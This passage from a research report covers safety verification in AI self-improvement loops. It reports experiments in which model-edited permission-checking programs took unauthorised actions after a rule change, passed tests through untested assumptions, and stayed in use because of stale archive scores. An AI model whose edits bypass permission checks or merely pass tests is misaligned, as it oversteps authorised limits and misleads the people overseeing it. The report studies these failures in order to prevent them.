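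The stricter limits also reject more good changes. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, 0.15% to 0.20% of runs had a false acceptance under the stricter limits, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% when each test had its own 5% limit. But the stricter limits used more evaluations and ended with lower performance in all four settings. Almost all the false acceptances they prevented involved changes that had no effect, so the extra protection was worth little in those simulations.

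Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, gives a formula for the trade-off. Suppose test results are normally distributed and safe candidates average d standard deviations better than unsafe ones. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the largest share of safe candidates that a test can accept is:

share accepted = Φ(Φ⁻¹(false-pass rate) + d)

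With d = 1, the loop accepts 26% of safe candidates at a false-pass rate of 5%, but only 1.3% at a rate of 0.0625%. With d = 3, it accepts 91% and 41%. Unless the test separates safe from unsafe candidates well, a run-level guarantee therefore makes the loop reject nearly all the safe ones. Scrivens shows that a formal proof of safety could avoid this trade-off, but such proofs are rarely available for an agent's behaviour.

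### The authorisation experiments

The most detailed evidence on minimum standards in self-improvement loops comes from *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (October 2026). Zhang and colleagues had language models repeatedly edit small programs that check for permission before they act. The tasks involved session access, writing files inside a permitted folder, tool approval, and user consent. In each generation, the model wrote two new versions, and the loop typically kept the cheapest program that passed the tests.

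A full permission check used about ten times as many resources as the action itself, so a program could save a lot by reusing an earlier answer. Reusing an answer is safe only if the program notices when permission has changed. The researchers recorded every action separately and counted a program as fully correct only if it also completed all permitted work, so refusing everything didn't count as a success.

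Three models, Qwen3 Coder, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each produced 24 lineages of programs. For four generations, every program the loop kept had passed the full set of tests. The researchers then introduced a new dependency. In one variant, permission could depend on a grant held further up a chain, and revoking that grant didn't change the version number that programs used to check whether a cached answer was still valid.

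Of the 24 programs from GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 now took unauthorised actions. Sonnet's programs took none but tended to miss permitted work. Qwen's programs remained correct, as did the founders, which checked permission every time. The optimised programs had relied on an assumption that the original tests never checked.

Editing the current program and applying the new tests soon fixed the problem, but choosing from an archive by old test results did not. The table shows the outcome for all 72 lines six generations after the change, grouped by which results the loop used.

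| Choice of program to edit | Choice of program to run | Unsafe on the updated tests | Unsafe on independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old results | Old results | 22 | 23 |
| New tests | Old results | 22 | 23 |
| Old results | New tests | 0 | 2 |
| New tests | New tests | 0 | 0 |

Testing only the programs chosen for editing did not change which programs ran. In 123 of the 132 cases where the loop ran an unsafe program, a new version that passed the test was already available.

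**Old scores in an archive.** A separate experiment used parts of two real search systems, OpenEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine. As mentioned earlier, old scores kept unsafe programs in use in 22 of its 48 runs, even though the archive contained correct alternatives. The same unsafe programs stayed in use through 100 rounds of editing. In one run, a program from round 3 remained ranked first because of its stored score of 0.108, although it scored zero under the new tests and the archive contained correct programs from rounds 9 and 13.

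When the stored scores were recalculated at round 20, no programs were unsafe on the updated tests at round 60. On independently written tests, 3 of the 48 programs were still unsafe, compared with 25 without the recalculation.

A loop can reject every new version and keep running an incumbent that has also failed. In one experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet each tried to repair the same 42 unsafe programs. In 14 of the 84 attempts, both new versions failed. In all 14 cases, keeping the incumbent left an unsafe program running, while returning to the founder restored safety.

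The founder is a good fallback only while it still passes. When another rule change made every stored program fail, including the founder, the only safe option was to pause. All 24 runs in that experiment had a working repair within two generations.

The success of repairs also depended on which program the editor started from. When the three weaker editors that had produced the 42 failures edited the failed program, 14 were still unsafe after six generations, compared with one when they edited the founder instead. The difference almost disappeared with GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet.

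**The cost of full testing.** In the largest experiment, with 288 starting points, loops that ran the full tests from the beginning produced only correct programs, which cost 43.4% less to run than their founders. Returning to an earlier program that still passed saved 43.5%. Loops that used only half of the test categories for the first three generations saved 60.9%, but only 193 of their programs were correct, and some of the savings came from skipping necessary checks. These figures exclude the cost of testing, which exceeded the savings when each version ran only one batch of work. With 100 batches per version, the total cost including testing was more than a third lower than the founder's.

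Most of the failures seem to have come from the edits themselves rather than from selection on cost. A smaller experiment on consent compared keeping the lowest-cost passing program with choosing arbitrarily among passing programs. When the editors were told to improve efficiency, Qwen's programs were unsafe in 57 of 72 generations under selection on cost and 56 under arbitrary choice. The counts were 7 and 5 for Sonnet, and zero under both rules for GPT-5.6 Sol. With only six starting points per editor, the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect of selection.

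The experiments used artificial tasks with a correct founder and reliable tests, which many real agents lack. Agents tested on airline and retail customer service showed no clear change in how often they proposed unauthorised actions as they evolved.

### Variation that selection cannot use

The loop can only select from the candidates it has. If all four have the same unsafe tendency, perhaps because they share a frozen model, no weight on safety will remove it. A minimum safety standard can at least stop the loop from running any of them, but a safer version has to come from a new edit or a different model.

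Selecting for safety helps only a little when the inherited differences in safety are small. If the invented loop selected only on its 100-prompt safety probe, the refusal rate would rise by 3.3 points per generation with an inherited spread of 4 points. With a spread of 1 point, it would rise by only 0.3 points, because most of the measured differences would be noise.

Selection also can't favour a difference that the test doesn't detect. One program in the authorisation experiments handled each kind of request correctly when that kind was tested alone. But after a change in permissions, checking one request updated a shared version number, which made an outdated answer to another request look current. The program passed every test in the updated set and failed only when independent tests mixed the kinds of request. A larger number of similar prompts would not have exposed the error, which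 appeared only under a new combination of events.
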